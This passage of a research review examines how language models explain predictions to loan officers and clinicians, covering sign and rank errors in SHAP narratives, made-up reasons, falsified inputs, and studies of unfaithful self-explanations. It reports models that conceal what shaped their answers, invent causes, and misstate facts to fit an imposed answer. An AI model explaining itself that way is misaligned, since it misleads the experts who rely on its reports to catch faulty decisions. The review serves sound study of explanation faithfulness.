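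Kruschel and colleagues propose an experiment that does, and their bike rental study was its trial run. They compare the deliberately weakened model with one trained on all the data. They expect the weaker model to fail in the ranges of temperature, wind speed and other inputs where the two differ most. Participants first practise on 16 cases, eight that the weaker model predicts well and eight badly, and learn the true number of rentals after each one. They can use the chat or the written answers only during this practice, and their bonus depends on the accuracy of their later predictions.

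Finally, they answer eight questions about how the model behaves and eight about where it makes large errors. These questions are needed because people could make better predictions without understanding the model. For example, most people know that strong wind discourages cycling, so they could use common sense to correct an implausible prediction.

In the trial run, chat users identified 34% of the error ranges and other participants 31%. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially, but about 20 people per group is too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

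The planned full study would add a group with no help, to show whether either kind of help is useful. It would also vary whether participants see explanation charts and feedback, and include a model that people cannot read directly, since the charts in the trial may already have been clear enough without a chat.

Another planned change is a more realistic error rate. People who see the model fail in half of the practice cases have good reason to look for errors, as did the students who checked maths solutions when nine out of ten were wrong. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in twenty cases has much less reason to look, and may have stopped by the time an error appears. The full study does not appear to have been published by October 2026, and it is not planned to test the effect of professional expertise, which is left for later work.

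## Errors when a language model puts a computed explanation into words

A reviewer needs an accurate account of a model's reasons to find a fault in them. When the dialogue model puts a computed attribution into words, it can misdescribe a correct attribution, and a reviewer who sees only the text cannot check it against the attribution.

### Value, sign and rank errors

A bank refuses any loan with a predicted probability of default above 0.35 (all figures in this example are invented). Its model's average output is 0.30, and one applicant's score is 0.41. The dialogue model receives a table of the four inputs that account for the difference, with the largest effect first.

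| Rank | Input | Applicant's value | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of loan | 48 months | +0.12 |
| 2 | Current account | None at this bank | −0.07 |
| 3 | Time in present job | 14 months | +0.05 |
| 4 | Other debts | €2,300 | +0.01 |

A faithful description might read:

> The 48-month term raised the predicted risk most. Having no current account at this bank had the second-largest effect and lowered the risk. The 14 months in the present job raised it, and the other debts of €2,300 raised it slightly.

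A faulty one might read:

> The main reason for the refusal was that the applicant had been in his present job for only 14 months. The 36-month term also raised the risk. He has no current account at this bank, so the bank can't see a record of regular income, which raised the risk further. Other debts of €2,300 played a small part.

The second text has a value error, because it misstates a fact about the applicant (the loan runs for 48 months). It also has a sign error, because it reverses the direction of an effect (the missing account lowered the risk), and rank errors, because it gets the order of importance wrong. Researchers score each type separately, as the share of statements that match the table. Three of the four values and three of the four signs are right, but only one of the four ranks is, because moving the job to the top pushed the loan term and the account down a place.

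The loan officer could catch the value error by checking the application. The sign error is harder to catch because the application doesn't show which way an input moved the prediction, and the wrong explanation sounds reasonable. If she passes that explanation on, the applicant may open an account to improve his chances, even though not having one counted in his favour.

### How often five language models made these errors

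In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) counted such errors in explanations for people who received an unfavourable decision. They trained prediction models on public data about German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people whose prediction led to a bad outcome, such as denied credit or, hypothetically, a denied promotion.

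Five language models then wrote an explanation of up to 250 words for each person. They received the person's data, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, along with the signs of those values. A sixth language model extracted the statements from each text without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers compared its output with the original data. They checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

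| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Every model stated at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset. Rank errors were more common but mostly mild, since 82% of them named the right three inputs in the wrong order. Sign errors were more serious because 86% of them presented a favourable input as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral, made this mistake with more than half of all favourable inputs, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

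Entries that sound bad but lower the predicted risk invite such errors. In the German credit data, three entries of this kind accounted for 43% of the sign errors: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and a credit history coded as "critical". GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. A bank that tested its chat only on applicants with unsurprising attributions would miss most of this problem.

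### Expectations that override the table and facts that change to fit the decision

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty texts and found two patterns. In the first, the language model followed a general expectation about the world instead of the table. The prediction model for the Saudi employees predicted who would leave their job, and it always counted one to five years of work experience in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The prediction model had learned the opposite, though the claim may be true of employees in general.

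The same kind of expectation can distort how factors are ranked. When GPT-4o mini explained credit decisions, it put the checking account first regardless of that factor's actual rank, apparently because account status usually matters in lending.

In the second pattern, none of the main inputs supported the decision, and the language model made up a reason. This happened often with the Portuguese students. For a third of them, all three main inputs pushed towards passing, yet the decision was to assign remedial classes. Many of these cases probably arose because the threshold was low, at a predicted 10% chance of failing. An accurate text would have told the student that the main factors were favourable and the threshold was strict. Mistral Large and Ministral instead presented strengths as weaknesses. Some students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges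 in the past".

GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. Some Saudi employees had received job offers from other companies, but the model replaced this entry with the most common value among accepted employees and wrote that they had received few outside offers. It then added a made-up argument based on the wrong value, suggesting that few offers might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

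The researchers found these two patterns in the texts and inferred the causes from them. A more direct test of the first cause would replace the names of the inputs with neutral codes. If the language model then correctly reported that "input 7 lowered the risk", its expectations about experience or bank accounts probably caused the reversal. The second pattern is probably worse for professional users. They should re-examine a decision that none of the main inputs supports, but the made-up reason hides this lack of support.

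### Why some groups got more errors than others

GPT-4o mini described the effect of limited work experience backwards for both men and women. The error affected women more often because 53% of the women in the Saudi sample had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the model correctly stated the direction of the most important input's effect for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

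The researchers changed one label at a time and confirmed that the data caused the gap. When they presented employees aged 21 to 30 as older but kept the rest of their data the same, accuracy on the most important input barely changed (34% before, 32% after). Accuracy was about twice as high for employees who really were older. Hiding sex and age from the language model would therefore not remove this kind of gap. GPT-4o mini also falsified the entry about job offers more often when these characteristics were hidden (20 of 38 cases) than when they were shown (6 of 38).

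After correcting for the large number of comparisons, the researchers found 19 significant disparities in accuracy. Some were differences between groups, and others were changes in the accuracy of one group's explanations when the researchers hid or swapped a characteristic. None occurred in the texts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most accurate and most expensive of the five models. These models usually handled the surprising inputs correctly, so they made few errors that could differ between groups. Claude got the sign wrong for only about 17 of some 1,200 inputs, which is too few to reveal a modest difference between groups.

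Accurate explanations could still differ between demographic groups in other respects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 17 of the 34 disparities in the choice of inputs to mention. When it was given the race of law school applicants, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a sentence saying that race and gender had played no role. The sentence was true, but it took up space in a short text. Explanations that included it mentioned 10.7% of the inputs outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for the others. In the student data, GPT-4.1 used less positive language for boys than for girls, but the gap disappeared when the researchers withheld the students' sex.

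The explanations showed no significant difference between social groups on any measure only when either of the two expensive models wrote them without being given the protected characteristics. This is a problem for hospitals and banks that want to keep personal data on their own servers, because the small models they could run there made the most errors. The study used one prompt, one generation per person and texts in English, and it did not test whether readers noticed the errors or acted on them.

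### A clinical system with almost no errors

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result from one American medical centre. The researchers used 42,464 visits to develop a model that predicts whether a mental health patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. A language model then wrote an explanation for clinicians based on the patient's SHAP values and data, statistics on the whole patient group and the ranges of each risk factor.

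Two experts independently reviewed 100 randomly selected explanations. They compared the numbers and attributions with the sources and judged whether the text was logical and medically sound. They found nothing wrong with 99. The other gave a risk factor as 92 instead of 93, an error they considered clinically insignificant.

This result shows that sign errors are avoidable, but not how rare they are. Finding no serious error in 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The paper does not name the language model that wrote the explanations, so readers cannot tell whether the result is due to a strong model or an easy task. The task may well have been easier, because the most important input was the number of recent visits. If more visits raised the risk, as one would expect, nothing about that input would have led the language model to reverse its effect. Van den Bulck and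 colleagues also looked only at unfavourable decisions, where a language model is more likely to present an input as a cause of the bad outcome.

The 99% accuracy that Ahmed and colleagues report refers to how accurately the language model put the computed explanations into words. The prediction models they tested identified only about a third of the patients who returned. A clinician could therefore read a faithful explanation of why a patient was rated low risk, and that patient could still return a week later. The researchers did not test how the explanations affected clinicians' decisions.

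### Correct inputs in a confusing format

Most of the evidence comes from single texts, but Feustel, Rach and colleagues tested replies to questions that people had asked in conversations about credit and diabetes predictions (*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*). They took 20 excerpts from an earlier study, had an OpenAI model write a new reply for each, and showed it beside the original template reply. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated both replies on a scale from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every pair.

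For the five questions that drew on SHAP, the experts gave the templates an average of 4.55 for factual correctness and the language model 2.35. Much of this gap probably came from the input. The model got a description of a bar chart instead of a plain table, and the designers had flipped the chart's axis so that positive bars always pointed towards a "good" prediction. The prompt explained this, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention and reversed the direction. It did much better with explanations that were already in words. For statements of medical or financial background knowledge, the experts rated its replies about as correct as the templates (4.60 and 4.52).

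Laypeople rated the language model's SHAP replies 3.29 for correctness and the templates 3.91, a difference that could be due to chance. They still tended to prefer the model's version. Across all 20 dialogues, both laypeople and experts found the model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Experts' average usefulness rating was 4.19 for the model's replies and 2.94 for the templates. So even people who noticed factual problems valued the wording. The templates were sometimes technical and clumsy, which made them easy to improve on.

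The correctness ratings are rough, because even the three experts who agreed most with one another hardly agreed on factual correctness across the whole set, and agreed only somewhat on the SHAP replies. Feustel and colleagues also name two different versions of GPT-4 as the model that wrote the replies. The safest lesson for designers is to give the dialogue model each effect in plain terms, such as "lowered the predicted risk", so that it doesn't have to interpret a colour or an axis.

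### Checking the text against the table

Software can check the text before anyone reads it, because the correct values are already in the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) builds this check into a loop. One agent writes the explanation. A second agent, normally the same language model with different instructions, reads only the text and some background on the dataset, and extracts the rank, sign and value it finds for each input. An ordinary program compares this list with the SHAP table and reports the mismatches. The first agent then revises the text, and the loop repeats.

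For the faulty loan paragraph above, the program would report a value error for the length of the loan, a sign error for the current account, and rank errors for three of the inputs. In the simplest version, the report includes the type of error but not the correct answer, which the writer has to find in the original table.

He and Martens started with 100 texts about five prediction tasks, including credit, diabetes and strokes, and deliberately chose the worst of four sets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in 30 texts. After one revision, 6 texts still had errors, and after two revisions, 3 did. When they replaced the single extracting agent with five different language models that voted on the text's content, one text still had errors. In other versions, the error report also included instructions for correcting each error, and another agent suggested ways to make the text flow better. The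 table gives the number of texts that still had reported errors after two revisions.

| Language model | Errors listed | Errors listed, five models vote | Errors listed with instructions | Instructions and suggestions on flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 15 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 7 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 15 | 13 | 28 |

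Three of the five models needed explicit instructions to correct most of their errors, while Claude and GPT-5 could usually correct them from just a list. The last column shows that trying to make a chat sound natural can introduce errors. The agent responsible for flow suggested grouping similar inputs together or changing an effect to match common sense, and both changes contradicted the table. Most of the resulting errors were in the ranks. Nearly half of Mistral's texts still had reported errors after two revisions.

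The researchers read the texts that failed and found many of the remaining errors were false alarms. If a text calls one effect "slight" and the next "minor", an extracting agent may put them in the wrong order even though the text did not. Voting reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them, because most of the models were wrong on some difficult texts. In several versions, voting made DeepSeek's results worse because weaker models outvoted its correct readings.

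Other errors survived because the feedback didn't help. One text listed its four inputs in the right order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The instructions were to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, and to change nothing else, so the phrase stayed. The only failure in the best version was a wrong savings value, which the writer never corrected because the report did not give the right one. In a more familiar kind of error, one DeepSeek text still followed common sense after two revisions, although the table contradicted it. Most models improved little more when allowed ten rounds instead of three.

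The reported success also depends on how well the extracting agent catches errors. If it overlooked an error, the loop stopped and the text counted as faithful. He and Martens examined the texts that failed but did not systematically examine those that passed. They relied on an earlier test by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues in which a similar method missed no errors. That result is encouraging, but the test used a different model and set of texts.

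The check would also delay replies in a live chat. In this loop, a reply that needs two revisions requires three extractions and two rewrites, or 17 calls to language models if five models vote on each extraction. The experiment did not measure the delay, but it might be acceptable for a loan officer who asks three questions about an applicant, because most replies would pass the first check and the voting models can run at the same time.

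### Limiting what the dialogue model can write

Another remedy is to prevent the errors. The dialogue model could fill in a form that only selects which inputs to mention, and a program could then insert the values, the order and the words "raised" or "lowered" from the table. This would rule out sign errors in the inserted text. The heart disease chat went further by using templates and not giving the dialogue model any results.

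It matters that the restriction applies to the output, because structured inputs make the task clearer but do not guarantee a faithful text. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (Wang, Jian and Wu, 2026) describes a system that predicts poor pain control after surgery and gives a language model the patient's data, the predicted probability and each input's contribution in structured form. The five models in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues also received their SHAP values in a fixed layout with the meaning of each sign explained, but the small models still reversed more than half of the favourable effects.

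Neither Van den Bulck and colleagues nor He and Martens tested a restricted output, so its benefit is an inference from how it works. Its drawback is easier to predict, because the more of the text a program supplies, the more the reply resembles the templates that Feustel's participants found less useful. For a credit decision, a reasonable compromise would be for the program to write the sentence about each input and the dialogue model to write only connecting text that makes no claims about causes or directions.

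### Vague and causal statements

A check against the table can only catch statements that the table contradicts. Suppose the loan officer reads in the chat that the applicant "has not been in his job for long". This is too vague to be a value error, but the officer would still have to look up how long the applicant has been in the job. The scoring used by He and Martens counts a missing value as correct, so a text without a single number would get a perfect score for values. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave missing values out of the score, which is fairer but doesn't penalise vagueness either.

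Causal statements are more of a concern because they sound informative. One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for a German loan applicant scored 100% for values, signs and ranks. It correctly reported that a low checking account balance had counted against him, but added that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which had raised concerns about his ability to repay. The SHAP table shows only that the balance raised the predicted risk, and the prediction model may have picked up a pattern unrelated to financial cushions.

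In the same text, the language model advised the applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48, as the step most likely to help. Eighteen months was roughly the average among approved applicants. But his predicted risk was 70%, far above the 25% threshold, and nothing in the input showed what his score would be with an 18-month loan. A what-if analysis could have calculated it in one step. The language model was following its prompt, which included instructions to explain why the inputs mattered and what the applicant should do next.

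Some causal statements also mislead readers about the decision itself. GPT-4o mini told a student that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school", although, according to the prompt, the prediction model had not used health. The text gave the correct value for health, and the statement did not count as a sign error because the researchers scored signs only for the three main inputs. They found the problem because they also recorded which characteristics each text mentioned.

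A designer can prevent some of these errors with rules, such as rejecting any text that mentions an input outside the table and allowing advice only after a what-if analysis. The reasons an explanation gives are harder to check. Judging whether a low balance signals that an applicant has little money in reserve takes knowledge of lending, and it may be impossible to tell from the attribution alone whether the decision model used the balance that way. The experts who reviewed the emergency department explanations assessed whether the reasoning was medically sound, but they were reading 100 finished texts. In a live chat, the clinician or loan officer has to judge the reasoning in each reply as it arrives.

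## When the language model has no computed explanation to work from

A reader or a program can check a reply against a SHAP table to see whether it states the right values and directions. A loan officer has no such table when she asks a general chatbot to guess another model's reasons, or asks a language model to explain its own recommendation. Unlike the chatbot's guess, a self-explanation comes from the model that made the recommendation, so it could contain real information about how that model decided. Researchers disagree about how much it contains.

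### Guessing another model's reasons

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested such guesses on loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. They trained two models to predict default from 24 inputs: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a tree-based XGBoost model. For each loan, they ranked the inputs by their contribution to the prediction, using the regression's weights or SHAP. They then tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 loans for each credit model, half of which that model had misclassified.

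When the prompt included the ranking, the language models reproduced it almost perfectly. The only error in 3,000 outputs was an input name that ended in "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". But this result shows only that the models can copy a list, because the prompt told them to copy the names in order and to ignore what they knew about credit. They wrote no sentences, and the list contained no directions of effect, so sign errors could not arise.

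The researchers then withheld the ranking. They gave the language models the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and asked them to name the four inputs that had contributed most. In another version, the prompt also contained two solved examples. The table gives the average share of the four inputs that the models got right.

| Language model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
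|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would give an average of 0.167. Without examples, three of the six results are below that and the other three are only slightly above it. Claude missed all four of the regression's main inputs for 381 of the 500 loans. The examples helped, but still only 21 of 3,000 lists contained all four correct inputs.

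Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general knowledge about credit. The scoring probably made the models' guesses look worse than they were, because some inputs are near-duplicates. In one ranking in the paper, the two most important inputs are the highest and lowest FICO score, which are the two ends of one narrow credit-score range. A chatbot that names the credit score only once, as a person would, can match only one of them, so a sensible list could still score badly. But the officer needs to know what this credit model used, which a sensible list doesn't tell her.

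The two examples were also unusual, since the researchers chose the loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk. One borrower in the regression examples had a recorded income of $6 million a year and wanted to borrow $5,000. More typical examples might have helped more, but they might still not have been enough for XGBoost, where the importance of an input can vary a lot from one borrower to the next.

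The guesses also depended on the form of the request. When the researchers asked for a ranking of all 24 inputs, without giving examples, GPT-4-turbo's top five shared 39% of their inputs with the regression's top five. This was about twice its score when it had to name only four, although it had the same information about the borrowers both times. Gemini never returned a complete ranking.

These results come from one dataset, and stronger language models now exist. A newer language model may have more information about lending, but that doesn't give it access to the bank's model. It could test the bank's model by rerunning it with different inputs, but then it would have computed results to work from.

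### Stated reasons and SHAP values in credit classification

When a language model makes the prediction itself, researchers can compute SHAP values for it by changing the inputs and asking for a new prediction. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, did this for three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B) that predicted whether LendingClub borrowers would repay. Each loan took about 440 model calls, so they used a sample of 250. They also asked each model whether each input would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

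In all three models' answers, a high ratio of debt to income counted against the applicant. The SHAP values agreed for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma, high ratios appeared to raise the predicted chance of repayment. Gemma's answer therefore matched what a lender would expect but partly contradicted its own predictions. For the loan's sub-grade, a detailed risk rating, the answers and the SHAP values agreed in all three models.

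This evidence is narrow because the paper examines only those two inputs closely, and the researchers asked about each input in general rather than about a particular loan application. The models wrote a short explanation with each prediction, but the paper does not report how often those explanations matched the SHAP values for the same loan. The contradiction in Gemma's case is a reason to test self-explanations, but it can't show how often they are wrong.

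AlMarri and colleagues also trained a conventional model, LightGBM, on the same data, and it predicted repayment better than any of the language models. Unexpectedly, higher interest rates pushed LightGBM's predictions towards repayment, while they had the opposite effect in all three language models. A chatbot guessing at LightGBM's reasons would probably tell the officer, wrongly, that a high interest rate had counted against the applicant.

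### Changing one concept at a time

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use a hiring example to introduce their more thorough test of self-explanations. They asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of cases, age in 62% and gender in none. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation gave her age and experience as an advantage, and again none mentioned gender.

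The full method turns this comparison into a score. A second language model, GPT-4o, first lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, genders and skills. It then rewrites the question several times, replacing or removing only one concept each time. The model under test answers the original question and each rewritten version 50 times, because its answers vary.

Matton and colleagues measure a concept's effect as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the change. If *p* is an answer's share before the change and *q* its share afterwards, the divergence is the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*) over all possible answers. It is zero when the change makes no difference. In the nurse example, the first candidate's share rose from 0.26 to 0.70 and the second's fell from 0.74 to 0.30. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74),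 or about 0.42. When a concept has several alternative values, the method averages their effects.

GPT-4o next reads the explanations and records the share of them that imply each concept influenced the answer. For gender, that share is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the measured effects and these shares across concepts. It is close to 1 when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter, and negative when they mostly cite the ones that don't. A single question has few concepts, so the researchers used a statistical model that combines information from all questions in a dataset.

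They applied the method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 patient cases from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the three models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. The individual cases are more informative. One bias question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. The models almost always answered that this was impossible to determine, and the two GPT models explained that the evidence was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had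 asked for help with measurements. The first answer was a good one, but the explanation for it was incomplete, because the evidence was just as ambiguous without the information about wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which makes models reluctant to judge people by social group.

In one medical case, a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder had collapsed, and Claude was asked for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival was the concept that most influenced Claude's answer, with an effect of 0.32, but none of its explanations implied that this had mattered. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who checked the explanation by reviewing her blood pressure and pulse would be reviewing facts that had hardly influenced the recommendation.

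The method relies on GPT-4o, which sometimes made mistakes when it rewrote questions or read explanations. The method can also underestimate the influence of related concepts, because if two facts in a patient's history imply each other, removing one may change little.

### The case that self-explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that research on self-explanations has focused too much on finding failures. In many earlier tests, researchers planted a misleading hint and checked whether the explanation mentioned its influence, or searched for errors in the reasoning. Newer models are misled by fewer hints and make fewer obvious errors, so these tests reveal less about them. The tests also don't measure how much a reader learns from an ordinary explanation. Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help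 an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

Suppose a language model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The researchers pick a second real patient from the dataset who differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. Another language model, the predictor, sees both patients and the decision about the first, and predicts what the first model will decide about the second. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers repeated this for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They averaged the results of five predictors.

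The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a net reduction of about 35% in the predictors' errors. This reduction ranged from 11% to 37% across the models. The gain persisted with different prompts and sets of predictors. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two people differed in race, sex or age, so they did not seem especially likely to omit a model's reliance on these characteristics.

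Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it, so the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation consistently helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This was also true of the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out hidden reasoning before they answer and so could not simply have summarised it. These results suggest that a language model has some information about its own decisions that an outside model lacks.

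However, that advantage is small. The GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the predictors' errors, and those written by other models removed 31.7%. In the other families, the advantage was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. So most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply by working out why someone might give a particular answer.

Some of the benefit also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in 18.2% when it had the explanation. However, an explanation that simply argued well for the first answer might have a similar effect. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. No people took part, so it is unknown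 how much a clinician or loan officer would gain.

The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Explanations removed 42.8% of the errors on the diabetes data but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For one model, Gemma 3 12B, explanations of moral choices made the predictions clearly worse.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. This happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models and up to 15% for the smallest models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The term "highly misleading" is slightly too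 strong for the measure, because some predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation.

### Reasons given before and after the answer

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a similar test to compare self-explanations with computed attributions. Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, small by current standards, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Software computed the attributions by altering parts of the passage and recording how the answer changed. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, the explanations had the following effects:

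| Explanation given to the predictor | Change in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| Template naming the most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reasons the model gave after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Template naming the most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |

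The third row is the most relevant to conversational explanations because users usually ask for reasons after seeing the answer. Reasons given after the answer helped, as Mayne and colleagues would expect, but a template with the most influential sentence helped at least three times as much. Much of the template's benefit disappeared when a language model reworded the attribution more fluently.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the improvement was not specific to Llama. In one example, the second question is about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions such an office. A reader learns from this that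 the question has no answer, which helps predict how any competent model will respond.

The two studies' findings on reasoning also differ. When Mayne and colleagues tested the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more useful than the raw reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The predictors may have had trouble finding the important parts in it. The tasks also differ, since reasoning about a passage can help with a second question on the same passage, whereas a patient record is useful mainly if the predictor knows how the model weighs each feature. Neither result supports a general rule that longer reasoning is a better explanation.

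### A helpful average and a single decision

A hospital choosing between two language models could reasonably prefer the one whose explanations make its behaviour easier to predict. But predictors given GPT-5.2's explanations were still wrong in about 18 of every 100 similar cases, and a clinician reviewing a single recommendation cannot tell from the explanation whether it is one of the misleading ones. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee for the worst case.

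An explanation can also predict behaviour well without naming its cause. Suppose a language model marks down loan applicants from one district, where most incomes are low, and attributes the resulting refusals to low income. This explanation lets the loan officer predict most of the refusals. When a well-paid applicant from the district applies, the model refuses her too, but cites her short employment history. Few applicants are like her, so her case would barely affect an average score for predictive accuracy, but it is the kind in which the officer most needs the real reason. If the explanation is the only justification in the file, a reader is unlikely to ask about the district.

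The officer could use the method of Matton and colleagues. She could enter the application again in a new session with a longer employment history, and then with a different district. Answers vary, so she would need to repeat each version several times. If only the change of district turned the refusal into an approval, she would have good evidence that the stated reason was not the main one. However, she has to suspect the district before she can test it.

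### Whether a follow-up question retrieves a cause

The officer's obvious next step is to ask the model why it gave that answer. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the reply comes from a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. This computation may use the information that produced the answer, or it may construct a plausible story from the answer alone. If the reply omits a known cause, the second computation may not have used that cause, or may have used it without naming it. Researchers can't tell which happened from a transcript and would have to examine the model's internal processing.

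Researchers can still test whether the reply names a cause that they planted themselves. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers insert a thought into the model's reasoning that leads it to leave something out of its answer, then ask it to explain the omission. For example, the thought that pseudoscientists often misuse Einstein's name might lead the model to leave him out. A reply counts as disclosure if it attributes the omission to the inserted thought, as fabricated if it gives a specific but false cause, and as evasive if it gives no real cause at all. As the title indicates, the models tended not to disclose the real influence. An inserted thought is an artificial cause, but it lets researchers know what the correct reply would be, which they rarely know for an ordinary decision.

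A reply can also sound insightful without helping to correct the error. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged which text a teenager had written, then were told the correct answer and asked to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of its 114 sessions, for example to admit that it had taken enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. It used such words far more than any other model, yet the same bias affected its judgements more than those of the others. The researchers conclude that these explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. Each session was separate, so the experiment did not test whether naming a bias improves a model's later judgements in the same conversation.

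Asking for the reasoning before the answer does not remove the problem. In an example from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers altered the internal state of a very small model to push its answer to a logic puzzle from "no" to "yes". In the puzzle, Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have come first. The reasoning came before the answer, but the model misstated a fact to support an answer that the researchers had already imposed. A careful reader could catch this error by checking the reasoning against the puzzle, as the students did with the faulty maths solutions.

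To make follow-up answers easier to check, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains a model to answer "why" with a report that pairs each cause with a change to the input and the measured effect of that change. The report also lists suspected causes that made no difference. For a loan refusal, it might state that changing the district raised approvals from 10% to 70% of repeated runs, while changing the employment history left them at 10% (invented figures). The officer could repeat those runs. She should also confirm that someone made them in the first place, since a model trained to write such reports could produce the percentages without running anything.

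## Distrust, shallow answers and long answers among expert users

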